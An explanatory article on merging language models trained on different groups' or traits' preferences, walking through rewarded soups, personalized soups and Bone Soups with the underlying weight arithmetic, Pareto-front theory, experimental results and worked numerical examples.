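# Merging models aligned to different groups' values for pluralistic or personalized alignment

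## What does it mean to merge models trained on different values?

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, someone with two differently trained copies of the same model can average each weight in one copy with the matching weight in the other. The result is a single model that is the same size as either original and takes no more computation to run. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how merging went from a niche technique to a mainstream part of model development within about two years. Researchers usually merge models to combine their skills, but since 2023 they have also used merging to combine values. They train one copy of a model on one group's preferences and another copy on a different group's, then merge the two in the hope of serving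 both groups.

Merging is worth trying because people disagree about what a good answer is. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would rather hear that healing takes time, without any mention of religion. More data will not settle which reply is right, because neither group is mistaken.

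The same team asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among ready-made replies to everyday prompts, and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. Within every country, people varied widely in whether they favored traditional or secular values, and in whether they emphasized security or self-expression. Almost all of the models' English replies favored secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

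Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. People rating the same reply gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. This probably overstates how much their values differ, since any gap on the five-point scale counts and people with similar values will sometimes choose 3 and 4. More importantly for merging, the team then trained copies of several models on different groups' ratings, and the copies behaved differently. For example, those trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

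### How a model acquires one set of preferences

A chatbot starts as a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large sample of text how to continue a passage. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They first use example answers that people have written. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, the shared starting point for the preference training that follows.

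In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. People are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers when the gap between their scores is wider. The language model then repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring answers in small, capped steps.

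Left to itself, the loop would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard goal, which in words is:

maximize: expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers, and it is zero when they are identical. β is the strength of the penalty. The best model under this goal gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

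To see what β does, suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the grieving user a religious or a secular reply, and a reward model trained on religious users scores the religious reply one point higher. The best model then gives the religious reply 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1. If a reward model trained on secular users scored the secular reply one point higher, the best model for that group would give the secular reply at the same rates. A smaller β therefore also moves the two groups' models further apart.

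Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. They inverted the known form so that the reward can be calculated by comparing the model's probabilities with those of the reference model. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. DPO is easier to implement, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for open-weight models, which outsiders can download and merge.

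In their usual form, both methods treat the annotators as one group. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard preference model assumes every annotator shares the same underlying preferences. If the religious and secular users are mixed together, training can fit only a single score gap between the two replies, which may suit neither group. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects on political grounds that people often call training on average preferences democratic, although it smooths over legitimate differences.

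Training a separate model for each group removes the assumption, but it needs data that can reveal the groups' differences. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary data collection often doesn't produce such data. When a model generated four candidate replies in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained any reply with traditional values, so annotators who wanted such a reply could rarely choose one. Asking a single model for four replies with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

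### The arithmetic of a merge

Suppose a developer now holds several value-specific models, all trained from one reference model. Subtract the reference model's weights from those of a value-specific model, number by number, and what remains is its delta: everything that the group's data changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced deltas under the name "task vectors" and showed that one can add, subtract and scale them. A merge adds a share of each delta to the reference model:

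merged weights = reference weights + λ₁ × delta₁ + λ₂ × delta₂ + …

The λs are the merge coefficients. In merges of values they are usually non-negative and sum to 1, so the formula gives a weighted average of the models themselves. Other kinds of merging drop that restriction. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) allows any real number, including negative ones, which push a model away from what it learned.

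Suppose a single weight is 0.50 in the reference model. Training on group A's preferences moves it to 0.80, and training on group B's moves it to 0.40, so the deltas are +0.30 and −0.10. With equal coefficients of 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.60. With 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, it is 0.50 + 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.70. If the deltas had been equal in size and opposite in sign, the equal merge would have returned the weight to 0.50, its value in the reference model. A real merge repeats this calculation for every weight.

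Keeping a full set of weights for every group takes a lot of storage, which is why much of this work uses adapters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the main weights and trained only two thin matrices, A and B, for each large matrix they wanted to change. The product of A and B is the delta. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this shrank the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions plus the original model take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

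*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) merges adapters by averaging their A matrices and their B matrices separately. Multiplying the two averages generally gives a different result from averaging the adapters' products, so the merge departs somewhat from the formula above.

The parents must have the same architecture so that their weights can be paired up. They also need a common starting point, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary and averaging can pair units that do different things. For example, a tiny network might have two internal units, one that multiplies the input by 4 and one that multiplies it by −4. Each unit passes on positive results and blocks negative ones, and the network adds up what they pass on, so inputs of 3 and −3 both give 12. Swapping the two units doesn't change the network's behavior. But averaging the original with the swapped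 copy, position by position, makes both multipliers 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input even though its parents always gave the same output as each other.

*Model Merging* (2026) identifies this symmetry as a primary obstacle to merging networks that began from different random weights. Fine-tuning from a shared model mostly avoids it because, as Song and Zheng explain, each unit keeps the role it acquired in pretraining. Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights only a little, which helps because, under a standard smoothness assumption, the maximum error that averaging can add grows with the square of the distance between the parent models. Song and Zheng warn that very different training settings, or changes that overlap and conflict, can still make a merge fail.

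### Comparing merges when values compete

A gain on one objective often costs something on another, so researchers need a way to call one model better than another without first deciding whose values count for more. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, use the Pareto front for this. One of their test cases is news summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Imagine four summarizers with these scores out of ten:

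| Model | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 |
| Q | 7 | 7 |
| R | 4 | 9 |
| S | 6 | 6 |

S is not on the Pareto front, because Q scores higher on both rewards. P, Q and R are on the front, because switching from any one of them to another raises one reward and lowers the other. Choosing among these three depends on a person's or group's priorities, written μ, meaning how much they care about each objective.

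A reader's priorities, μ, can differ from the merge coefficients, λ, that serve that reader best. A reader who cares equally about completeness and accuracy has μ = (0.5, 0.5), but the best merge for them might have λ = (0.7, 0.3), for instance because training for accuracy moved the weights much further. Developers can set λ equal to μ without testing it, or try many values of λ and keep the one that scores best on test examples. Either way, they choose λ after training. This is the main appeal of a rewarded soup, Rame and colleagues' term for a merge of models that each learned from a different reward. The older approach mixes the rewards before training and needs a new training run for every set of priorities.

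### Who the merge is for

The same formula can produce one merged model for everyone, one for each group, or one for each user. Discussions of merging often treat these as the same, though they raise quite different problems.

When a merged model is meant to serve everybody, the models that go into it are typically models of different communities. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) lists merging among the ways to combine such models. The merging coefficients determine each community's share in a model that all of them have to use, so setting them is a collective decision, much like allotting seats in a parliament.

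Making a separate merge for each group makes each merge less consequential, since religious and secular users need not share a model. Someone still has to define the groups, and people within a group also disagree. Ali and colleagues measured how consistently members of the same group rated toxicity and found agreement between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

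When a merged model is meant for a single user, the models that go into it tend to represent traits rather than people. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained six models, one for each trait in three pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one trait from each pair, and the system merges those three models on request, with coefficients that sum to 1. Six models cover only eight combinations, but with ten such pairs, twenty models would cover 1,024. Because the result serves only one person, the question of how to weight different groups fairly mostly disappears. However, the user can choose only among traits that someone decided to train.

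Deciding whom a merged model is for does not settle how it should behave. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates the question of whose preferences set the standard from the question of whether the model should present a range of views, adopt a view on request, or vary its answers as a population does.

### An average of weights is not yet an average of values

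Merging combines the models' weights, but users see only the merged model's answers. If an equal merge of the religious and secular models received the grieving user's message, it might reply religiously half the time and secularly the other half, which would be an average in behaviour. It might write one reply that both groups find acceptable, which would be a compromise. Or it might write muddled condolences that comfort neither group.

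Averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their behavior, because a network multiplies weights from successive layers together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in a row. In the reference model both weights are 2, so the network multiplies its input by 4, but both groups would prefer 3. Training on group A's data achieves this with weights of 1 and 3, and training on group B's data with weights of 3 and 1. An equal merge of the two models has weights of 2 and 2, so it multiplies by 4 again. The example is contrived, and two models trained from the same starting point toward the same goal would often change in similar directions, but it shows that a merged model does not automatically keep what its parent models agree on.

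Tsoi and Dönmez tested how closely merging matches direct training in a model with 7 billion weights. They trained versions at several balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, merged neighbouring versions, and compared each merge with a model trained directly at the balance in between. Averaged over the two scores, the merges were off by 1.14 points, compared with 1.69 for the nearest version already trained. At the balance closest to pure helpfulness, however, the merge fell well short on helpfulness. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They call merging "an interpolation heuristic, not an optimization procedure", since it includes no step that checks the merged model against its intended goal. Neighbouring versions from one family are also an easy case. Models trained for groups that want opposite things may be much further apart,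 and the arithmetic alone cannot show whether their merge would behave as an average, a compromise or a muddle.

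## What did the first experiments with merged preferences show?

Later work on merged preferences builds on two studies from 2023. Rame and colleagues, who presented their study that year at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, developed rewarded soups to avoid retraining a model for every possible balance between rewards. They used reward models to score the answers. Jang and colleagues, whose study appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, developed personalized soups to give each user a model with that user's own combination of traits. They had GPT-4 and paid workers choose between the answers of competing models.

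### The straight line between two models

Both teams took the word "soup" from *Model soups* (2022), which reported that averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model often gives a better model than picking the best version. Those versions were all trained for the same goal and differed only in their training settings, so averaging mainly evened out accidental differences from training.

An average like this can only work if the models on the straight line between the parents are also good. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this for image classifiers. They made two copies of a partly trained network and finished training them on the same images in different random orders. Then they merged the copies in 30 evenly spaced proportions and measured the error barrier, which is the highest error rate along the line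 minus the average error rate of the two ends. They called two networks linearly connected if the barrier was close to zero, which in practice meant up to two percentage points.

The result depended on when the copies separated. If they separated at the start of training, merges of all but the smallest network did no better than random guessing. The barrier vanished once the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network, and the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

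Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. They did find one between networks trained from scratch, even when those networks began with identical random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also ended up with much closer weights. On a task with clip-art images, the distance between them was 178, compared with 822 for pairs trained from scratch.

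In these experiments, both parent models had the same objective, and a single error rate measured how good a merge was. Parents that represent different preferences have different objectives, so a merge could do well by one parent's standard and badly by the other's.

### How to make a rewarded soup

Rame and colleagues start with one reference model and a list of rewards. In their text experiments, the reference model was LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on example instructions. They make one copy of the model per reward and train each copy with PPO on that reward alone, using adapters to save memory. Training doesn't require sharing data between copies, so separate organizations could train them on private datasets.

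Once the user's preferences are known, the developer draws many sets of merge coefficients at random, builds the merge for each set, and scores its answers to some validation prompts by the user's standard. The developer then chooses the merge with the best score and runs only that one at inference. Selection requires running the merged models a good deal, but no further training.

Mixing the rewards before training requires a new training run for every set of priorities μ. To cover every combination of priorities in steps of 0.1, a developer would need 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four, whereas a rewarded soup needs only one run per reward.

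Rame and colleagues also had a political reason for choosing the proportions after training. When a company trains a single model, its engineers fix the trade-off before the people affected can see what it does. If the proportions stay open, those people can compare finished models and argue about them.

### Two working hypotheses

The method depends on two assumptions, which Rame and colleagues call working hypotheses because they could prove approximate versions only for a simplified case. Write θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the weights of the trained copies, and Rₖ(θ) for the average score that reward k gives to the answers of a model with weights θ. Linear mode connectivity then requires, for every reward k and every choice of merge coefficients:

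Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + λ₂Rₖ(θ₂) + …

On every reward, the merged model must score at least as high as the average of its parents' scores, weighted the same way as the merge. For example, of the imaginary summarizers from earlier, P scores 9 for completeness and 4 for accuracy, while R scores 4 and 9. An equal merge of the two must score at least 6.5 on both.

Tossing a coin for each article to decide whether P or R summarizes it would give exactly 6.5 on both rewards without any merging. Linear mode connectivity therefore means that a merge is at least as good, on every reward, as choosing a parent at random in the same proportions. This guarantee is useful but modest, because it doesn't show that the merge is the best available compromise.

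The Pareto hypothesis is stronger:

{λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σλᵢ = 1} is a Pareto coverage set of {R₁, R₂, …}

In words, for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, there is a merge that achieves it. The summarizer that scores 7 and 7 satisfies linear mode connectivity, but it would not be on the front if direct training on both rewards could produce a model that scores 8 and 8. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, since a better algorithm or more data might always push it outward. Rame and colleagues therefore compared their merges with models they had retrained for particular priorities, keeping everything else in the training the same.

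If the Pareto hypothesis holds, then for any user whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of the rewards, some merge is as good as any model that this kind of training can produce. In a test on image captions, setting the merging weights equal to the user's reward weights (λ = μ) came close to the best result. The guarantee doesn't cover users whose satisfaction isn't a weighted sum, such as an editor who rejects any summary with a factual error, however complete it is. The team acknowledged this limit, but in the caption tests, merging still improved scores on some measures that were not weighted sums of the training rewards.

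### Results on summaries and chat

In the best text experiments, models wrote one-sentence summaries of Reuters news articles and Reddit posts, with the same two rewards, completeness and factual accuracy. For both kinds of text, Rame and colleagues found that merges scored above the straight line between the two parents, as linear mode connectivity requires. A model retrained with equal priority on each reward landed on the curve formed by the merges' scores, as the Pareto hypothesis predicts for that one point.

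To compare whole curves, the researchers retrained models with several different priorities among the rewards and calculated a hypervolume for each method. With two rewards, this is the area between a method's curve and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

| Summaries of | Rewarded soup | Retraining for each priority setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

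The soup left about 8% more area uncovered than retraining did on news and about 1% less on Reddit, so retraining was somewhat better on news and the methods practically tied on Reddit. The soup needed only two training runs, though. Longer training might have made the parent models too different to merge, so the team also doubled the number of passes through the news data, and the merges still did well.

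A reward model can give a high score to bad prose, so the researchers checked the quality of the summaries separately by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. The perplexity of the merged models' summaries fell between that of their parent models' summaries. The published examples are grammatical, except that some stop mid-sentence at the length limit.

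One of those examples used an article about mobs in Malawi attacking suspected vampires. The parent trained for completeness described the killings and the no-go zones that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared. The parent trained for accuracy wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The merges' outputs generally got shorter as the accuracy parent's share rose, but those with a share of 20% to 40% also included a death toll of nine, which neither parent had mentioned. In the outputs with a share of 50% to 80%, the mobs arrested people, while in the one with 90%, the authorities made the arrests. A single article proves little, but these sentences are clearly not blends of the parents' sentences.

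The other text experiments covered technical questions from Stack Exchange, movie reviews and a general assistant. For the assistant, the team also trained four copies, each on a different reward model, and merged them in equal proportions. They took the result as confirmation that merging can handle more than two rewards. They didn't test other proportions of the four, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

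### Where rewarded soups fell short

Rame and colleagues also experimented with images and a simulated walking robot, and some of these experiments are more informative about conflict than the text experiments. They generally found that merging did better relative to retraining when the rewards were similar.

Image captioning is a clear example of this pattern. Researchers score captions with several standard formulas, most of which reward overlap in wording with captions that people wrote. The soup did better than retraining when the two rewards were similar formulas, but worse when one of them was METEOR. That formula was an outlier, and training on it made the captions worse by the other measures.

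Results were similar for an image generator. Merging two copies trained on different models of aesthetic taste beat retraining. The team then added a third reward for images that a detector judged safe for work. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with the two aesthetic rewards, and retraining on all three scored higher than merging. The team concluded that merging would probably do worse when rewards are fully opposed, since opposed training would move the copies further apart and might break linear mode connectivity.

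A caption test also produced a direct exception to the Pareto hypothesis. A model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards was added as an extra ingredient, halfway between the specialists. The new merges scored better than the old ones, so the original soup had not reached the Pareto front, even with two rewards that worked fairly well together. A developer with spare budget could train a few such intermediate models and merge between neighbors.

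In another experiment, the model had to draw a box around the object that a phrase described. The team trained three copies to specialize in small, medium and large objects, and training for small objects made a copy worse at large ones. An equal merge of all three performed about as well as the reference model, which had none of this training. This resembles the earlier arithmetic example, in which opposite deltas cancel and the weight returns to its starting value. Retraining on all three rewards together did no better, so the cause may be the task more than the merging. Still, it is worth checking that an equal merge beats the reference model before using it to serve several groups.

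### Personalized soups

Jang and colleagues considered the earlier text experiments too easy because most of the reward models came from the same data. They wanted preferences that really differ, so they used the three pairs of opposed traits already described, which combine to make eight types of user.

Their reference model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took 10,000 prompts and used a larger model, Tulu-30B, to generate two answers to each that were meant to show a given trait. GPT-4 served as the annotator and chose the answer that showed more of the trait. Comparing two answers that were both meant to be friendly gave the reward model too little to learn from, so the team added a neutral answer and one with the opposite trait. PPO training then produced the six value-specific models.

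The most important comparison was with a single model trained on all eight combinations. During training, each prompt came with three instructions, such as to be simple, thorough and friendly, and the reward was the average score for those three traits. Another baseline used the same instructions without this training. The remaining baselines were ordinary RLHF on general preferences, a model trained to imitate the answers GPT-4 preferred, and plain Tulu-7B with no information about the user.

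The test used 50 open-ended prompts, including questions about Swiss holidays and financial markets. A judge compared two models' answers on each of the user's three traits, and the model that won more traits than it lost won the comparison. GPT-4 judged answers to all 50 prompts for each of the eight types, and 24 crowdworkers judged 30 comparisons per type. The win rates below leave out ties and average each method's results against the five others.

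| Method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Win rate, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized soup | 55.23 | 55.29 |
| One model trained on all combinations | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Imitation of preferred answers | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Instructions in the prompt only | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Tulu-7B | 44.04 | 42.36 |

GPT-4 ranked the soup first, while the human judges ranked it second to the model trained on all combinations. The human ranking deserves more trust because GPT-4 had also labeled the training data, so its judgments partly measured how well the models had learned its own preferences. The team had also used the 50 test prompts to decide which version of each trained model to keep, which probably inflated the scores of all the trained models.

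Neither ranking is secure. In direct comparisons, people preferred the soup 67 times and the all-combinations model 86 times, with 87 ties. If each preference were equally likely, a split at least that uneven, excluding ties, would occur about one time in seven. GPT-4 favored the soup by 174 to 154, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. Some of the human win rates also don't match the counts in the paper's appendix. Recalculated from those counts, the averages are about 54.2% for the soup and 57.2% for the all-combinations model, so the order stays the same. Together, the results suggest that merging came close to training on all combinations and may have been slightly worse.

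Putting the instructions in the prompt did much worse with human judges than with GPT-4. It also hurt general helpfulness, which the team measured by asking GPT-4 which answer was better overall, without mentioning the traits. Ordinary RLHF did best on that measure. The soup did about as well as plain Tulu-7B, so personalization did not make the reference model less helpful, but users missed the improvement that RLHF would have brought. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a judge who knows nothing about the user will usually mark down an answer that is unfriendly on purpose.

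### Adding a new preference

The practical case for merging is stronger when new preferences are added over time. Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, to the friendly and unfriendly ones, which raised the number of user types from eight to 16. For the soup, they trained two new models and reused the other six, but they had to retrain the competing model on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as judge, the soup won 59.06% of the comparisons, excluding ties. Humans did not evaluate the new styles, and in an earlier comparison human judges had reached the opposite verdict from GPT-4.

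The team describes the growth in training as linear for a soup and exponential for its rival, because each new pair of traits adds two models to a soup but doubles the number of combinations. The rival still needs only one training run, compared with six for the soup in the original experiment, but the team claims that this run has to cover every combination, which becomes impossible after a few dozen pairs. However, a model trained on a sample of the combinations might handle the rest, as language models often follow instructions in new combinations. The experiments trained the rival on every combination, so they don't show how well it would have performed with fewer.

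### How much conflict was there?

Jang and colleagues describe the preferences they tested as conflicting, and they do conflict between users, since one person may want a friendly answer and another an unfriendly one. But each user picks one side of each opposing pair, so no merge combined the friendly model with the unfriendly one. The experiments show that a model can combine simplicity, brevity and friendliness, but they did not test whether one model can serve people who want opposite things, as a merge for a whole population must.

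The traits also concern style, and an answer can be simple, short and friendly at once. But a reply to the grieving user described at the start cannot both affirm the user's faith and leave religion out. Moral and political disagreements often involve similarly incompatible preferences, and neither study trained models on them.

Merged models did not always show all the requested traits, even when those traits were compatible. The team published one answer for each of the 16 user types to the question of whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The merge for someone who wanted an expert, concise and sassy answer produced a long, dry paragraph on botany. The merge for a simple, concise and sassy answer began, "A banana is not a fruit nor a her. It is a plant! Duh!", which is sassy but wrong. Small models of that period made such mistakes without merging too, and without the parent models' answers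 to the same question, it is impossible to tell how much merging contributed to these failures.

Most of the text experiments with rewarded soups involved even less disagreement. In the Stack Exchange, movie review and assistant experiments, the reward models differed in architecture and training, but all of them scored answers for adequacy. The assistant's prompts came from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, but there was no separate reward for harmlessness. Merging in that case is closer to averaging several examiners' marks for the same quality than to settling a dispute. Completeness and accuracy do conflict in summaries, since a longer summary has more room for mistakes, and it was also on news summaries that retraining did better than merging.

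Together the two studies make a good case for merging when preferences are compatible or nearly so. The experiments with METEOR and the safety detector suggest that merging's advantage shrinks or disappears as preferences diverge. Since 2025 researchers have tested stronger conflicts. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied objectives that compete during training, and *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used data in which helpfulness and harmlessness often favor opposite answers. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) reports that a merged model can do badly on every objective at once if its parent models differ too much.

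## When does averaging weights give the best trade-off?

Rame and colleagues analyzed a simplified case, in which each reward is a quadratic function of the model's weights, to explain why their merges did about as well as direct training. The analysis is a good argument for merging, but it also implies that the best merge coefficients usually differ from a user's priorities and that even the best merge can fall short of direct training.

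### The argument for averaging

A group's reward can be pictured as a landscape in which each location is a setting of the model's weights and the height is the model's average score. Training climbs towards a peak. Near the peak of a smooth hill, the height lost grows with the square of the distance, so going twice as far loses four times as much height. With a merge halfway between two groups' peaks, each group therefore loses only a quarter of what it would lose by adopting the other group's model. If a coin toss decided between the two models, each group would lose half of that full amount on average.

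The quadratic picture is accurate only over short distances, which is another reason why the models need a shared starting point.

In the simplest version of the analysis, each reward falls equally steeply in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ × ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

Here θᵢ is the weights of the model trained on reward i, ‖θ − θᵢ‖ is the distance from that model, and ηᵢ is the steepness. Rame and colleagues proved that for any priorities μ, the best possible model is a merge of the trained models, with each coefficient λᵢ proportional to μᵢ × ηᵢ. If a user cares equally about two rewards but the second falls four times as steeply, the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. Setting λ equal to μ is optimal for every user only if all the rewards are equally steep.

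In a real network, steepness also varies from weight to weight. Changing a particular weight might ruin a summarizer's accuracy while hardly affecting its completeness. Rame and colleagues' second result covers this case for two rewards. Each weight then has its own best coefficient, but an ordinary merge uses the same coefficient for all of them, so it loses some reward.

They proved an upper limit on the loss. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness on any single weight, and suppose that each reward would fall by the same amount, Δ, if its users had to switch to the other model. For equal priorities, their formula simplifies to:

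shortfall of the best merge ≤ ¼ × ((M − 1) / (M + 1))² × Δ

The limit is zero when the rewards are equally steep on every weight (M = 1). It rises to 2.8% of Δ when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10, and never exceeds 25%.

Rame and colleagues' hypotheses hold "approximately" in this sense. The proof assumes that the rewards are quadratic, that the effects of different weights on a reward add up, and that each training run reaches the peak of its reward. It also assumes that the user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the rewards and that the developer finds the best λ. Real training often stops before the peak, partly because the KL penalty limits how far the model moves. M is a maximum over billions of weights, so a single weight that affects one reward greatly and the other hardly at all is enough to make M enormous. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why merging tends to work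 than for guaranteeing that a particular merge will.

### A model with two weights

A small example in *Bone Soups* shows what can go wrong. Xie and colleagues consider a model with only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Both rewards have a maximum of 0. Training on r₁ alone leads to the point (1, 1), and training on r₂ alone leads to (3, −1). The factor of 4 makes r₂ steeper than r₁ in the y direction, but they are equally steep in the x direction.

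Now take a user who cares equally about both rewards. In the x direction, the best compromise is halfway, at 2. In the y direction, mistakes cost r₂ four times as much, so the best value lies four-fifths of the way from 1 to −1, at −0.6. Merging can reach only the points on the straight line between the two trained models, which has the following scores:

| Model | Position (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Average |
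|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on r₁ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Trained on r₂ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal merge | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best merge | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Trained on the average of both | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The equal merge scores 0.9 below the best possible model. About 0.64 of that gap comes from choosing the wrong coefficients, and the rest has a separate cause. For equal priorities, the best coefficients are about 0.29 and 0.71, because r₂ is steeper overall. A developer could find these by testing merges on examples.

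The other 0.26 remains even with the best coefficients, because the line doesn't pass through the best point. The line also misses the Pareto front, since some models off the line beat the best merge on both rewards. One such model, at (2.01, −0.61), scores −3.61 on r₁ and −1.59 on r₂. Rame and colleagues' formula for this case allows a shortfall of up to 0.62, so the example is well within the limit.

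All of these merges still satisfy linear mode connectivity because both rewards are concave, meaning that they curve downwards in every direction. The equal merge scores −2 and −5, whereas choosing between the trained models by coin toss would average only −4 and −10. But a different compromise would have scored higher than the equal merge on both rewards.

Using a separate coefficient for each weight would solve the problem in this example. With equal coefficients for x, and 0.2 and 0.8 for y, the merge gives exactly (2, −0.6). Rame and colleagues suggest combining their method with an existing technique of this kind, which estimates steepness from the Fisher information. However, the Fisher information is difficult to calculate for networks with billions of weights.

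### The gap between priorities and coefficients in real models

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* describes setting λ equal to μ as simpler and more efficient than searching for the best coefficients. This shortcut worked well in Rame and colleagues' caption test, but the gaps were larger in later experiments.

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in models with 7 billion weights. For each prompt, they tried many merge coefficients and kept the ones whose answer best satisfied the user's priorities according to the reward models. They compared these merges with ones that used λ = μ for every prompt. On a task that balanced helpfulness against safety, choosing the coefficients raised the score by 12.4% for a user with equal priorities, and by 1.5% to 13.1% across all the priorities they tested. On news summaries with three rewards,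 the improvement reached 24.7%.

The team describes these figures as upper limits because the method chooses after the answers are scored. Some of the improvement probably comes from chance, since the method picks the best of many answers. Even for a user who cared only about helpfulness, where the helpfulness model should be hard to beat, the score rose by 6.4%. The figures also combine two effects, since a single fixed λ may be wrong for the user overall, and the best λ may change with the prompt because a dangerous question calls for more caution than a harmless one.

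*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers a person's priorities from pairwise choices and uses them directly as merge coefficients, rather than choosing coefficients prompt by prompt. For image captions, the researchers compared these merges with the 21 individual models, an equal merge and twenty random merges. The merge based on the inferred priorities generally wasn't the one that best satisfied them.

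Kong and colleagues use a small additional network to set new coefficients at every layer as the model processes a prompt. When they restricted it to one set of coefficients for all layers, the trade-offs were much worse, which fits Rame and colleagues' explanation of the loss. The full system is not a single merged model, however, because it has to keep all the adapters loaded and combine their outputs.

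### Training on blends of rewards

Xie and colleagues' remedy, Bone Soup, is to train each model that goes into the merge on a blend of rewards in which one dominates, instead of on a single reward. With two rewards and a dominant share of 0.6, one model learns from 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and the other from 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂.

In the two-weight example, training on these blends produces models at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their equal merge is at (2, −0.58) and scores −2.601, just below the maximum of −2.6. It scores this well because the two new models lie on the Pareto front, on either side of the target, and the front is nearly straight between them.

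With more rewards, each model gives the share b to its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. (Xie and colleagues call this share β, which in the rest of this subject usually means the KL penalty.) Written as a table with one column per model, the shares form a circulant matrix B, in which each column is a shifted copy of the one before. For three rewards and b = 0.6:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
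|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of reward 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share of reward 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The merge coefficients then have to undo the blending. Xie and colleagues choose them so that the blends, combined in the proportions λ, add up to the user's priorities. In matrix notation this means Bλ = μ, so λ = B⁻¹μ. For this matrix, the solution is simple:

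λᵢ = (μᵢ − c) / (b − c)

where c is the share that each model gives to each of the other rewards. With two rewards and b = 0.6, a user with priorities of 0.5 and 0.5 gets equal coefficients, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first model unchanged. A user with 0.7 and 0.3 gets coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. The negative coefficient pushes the merge beyond the first model, away from the second.

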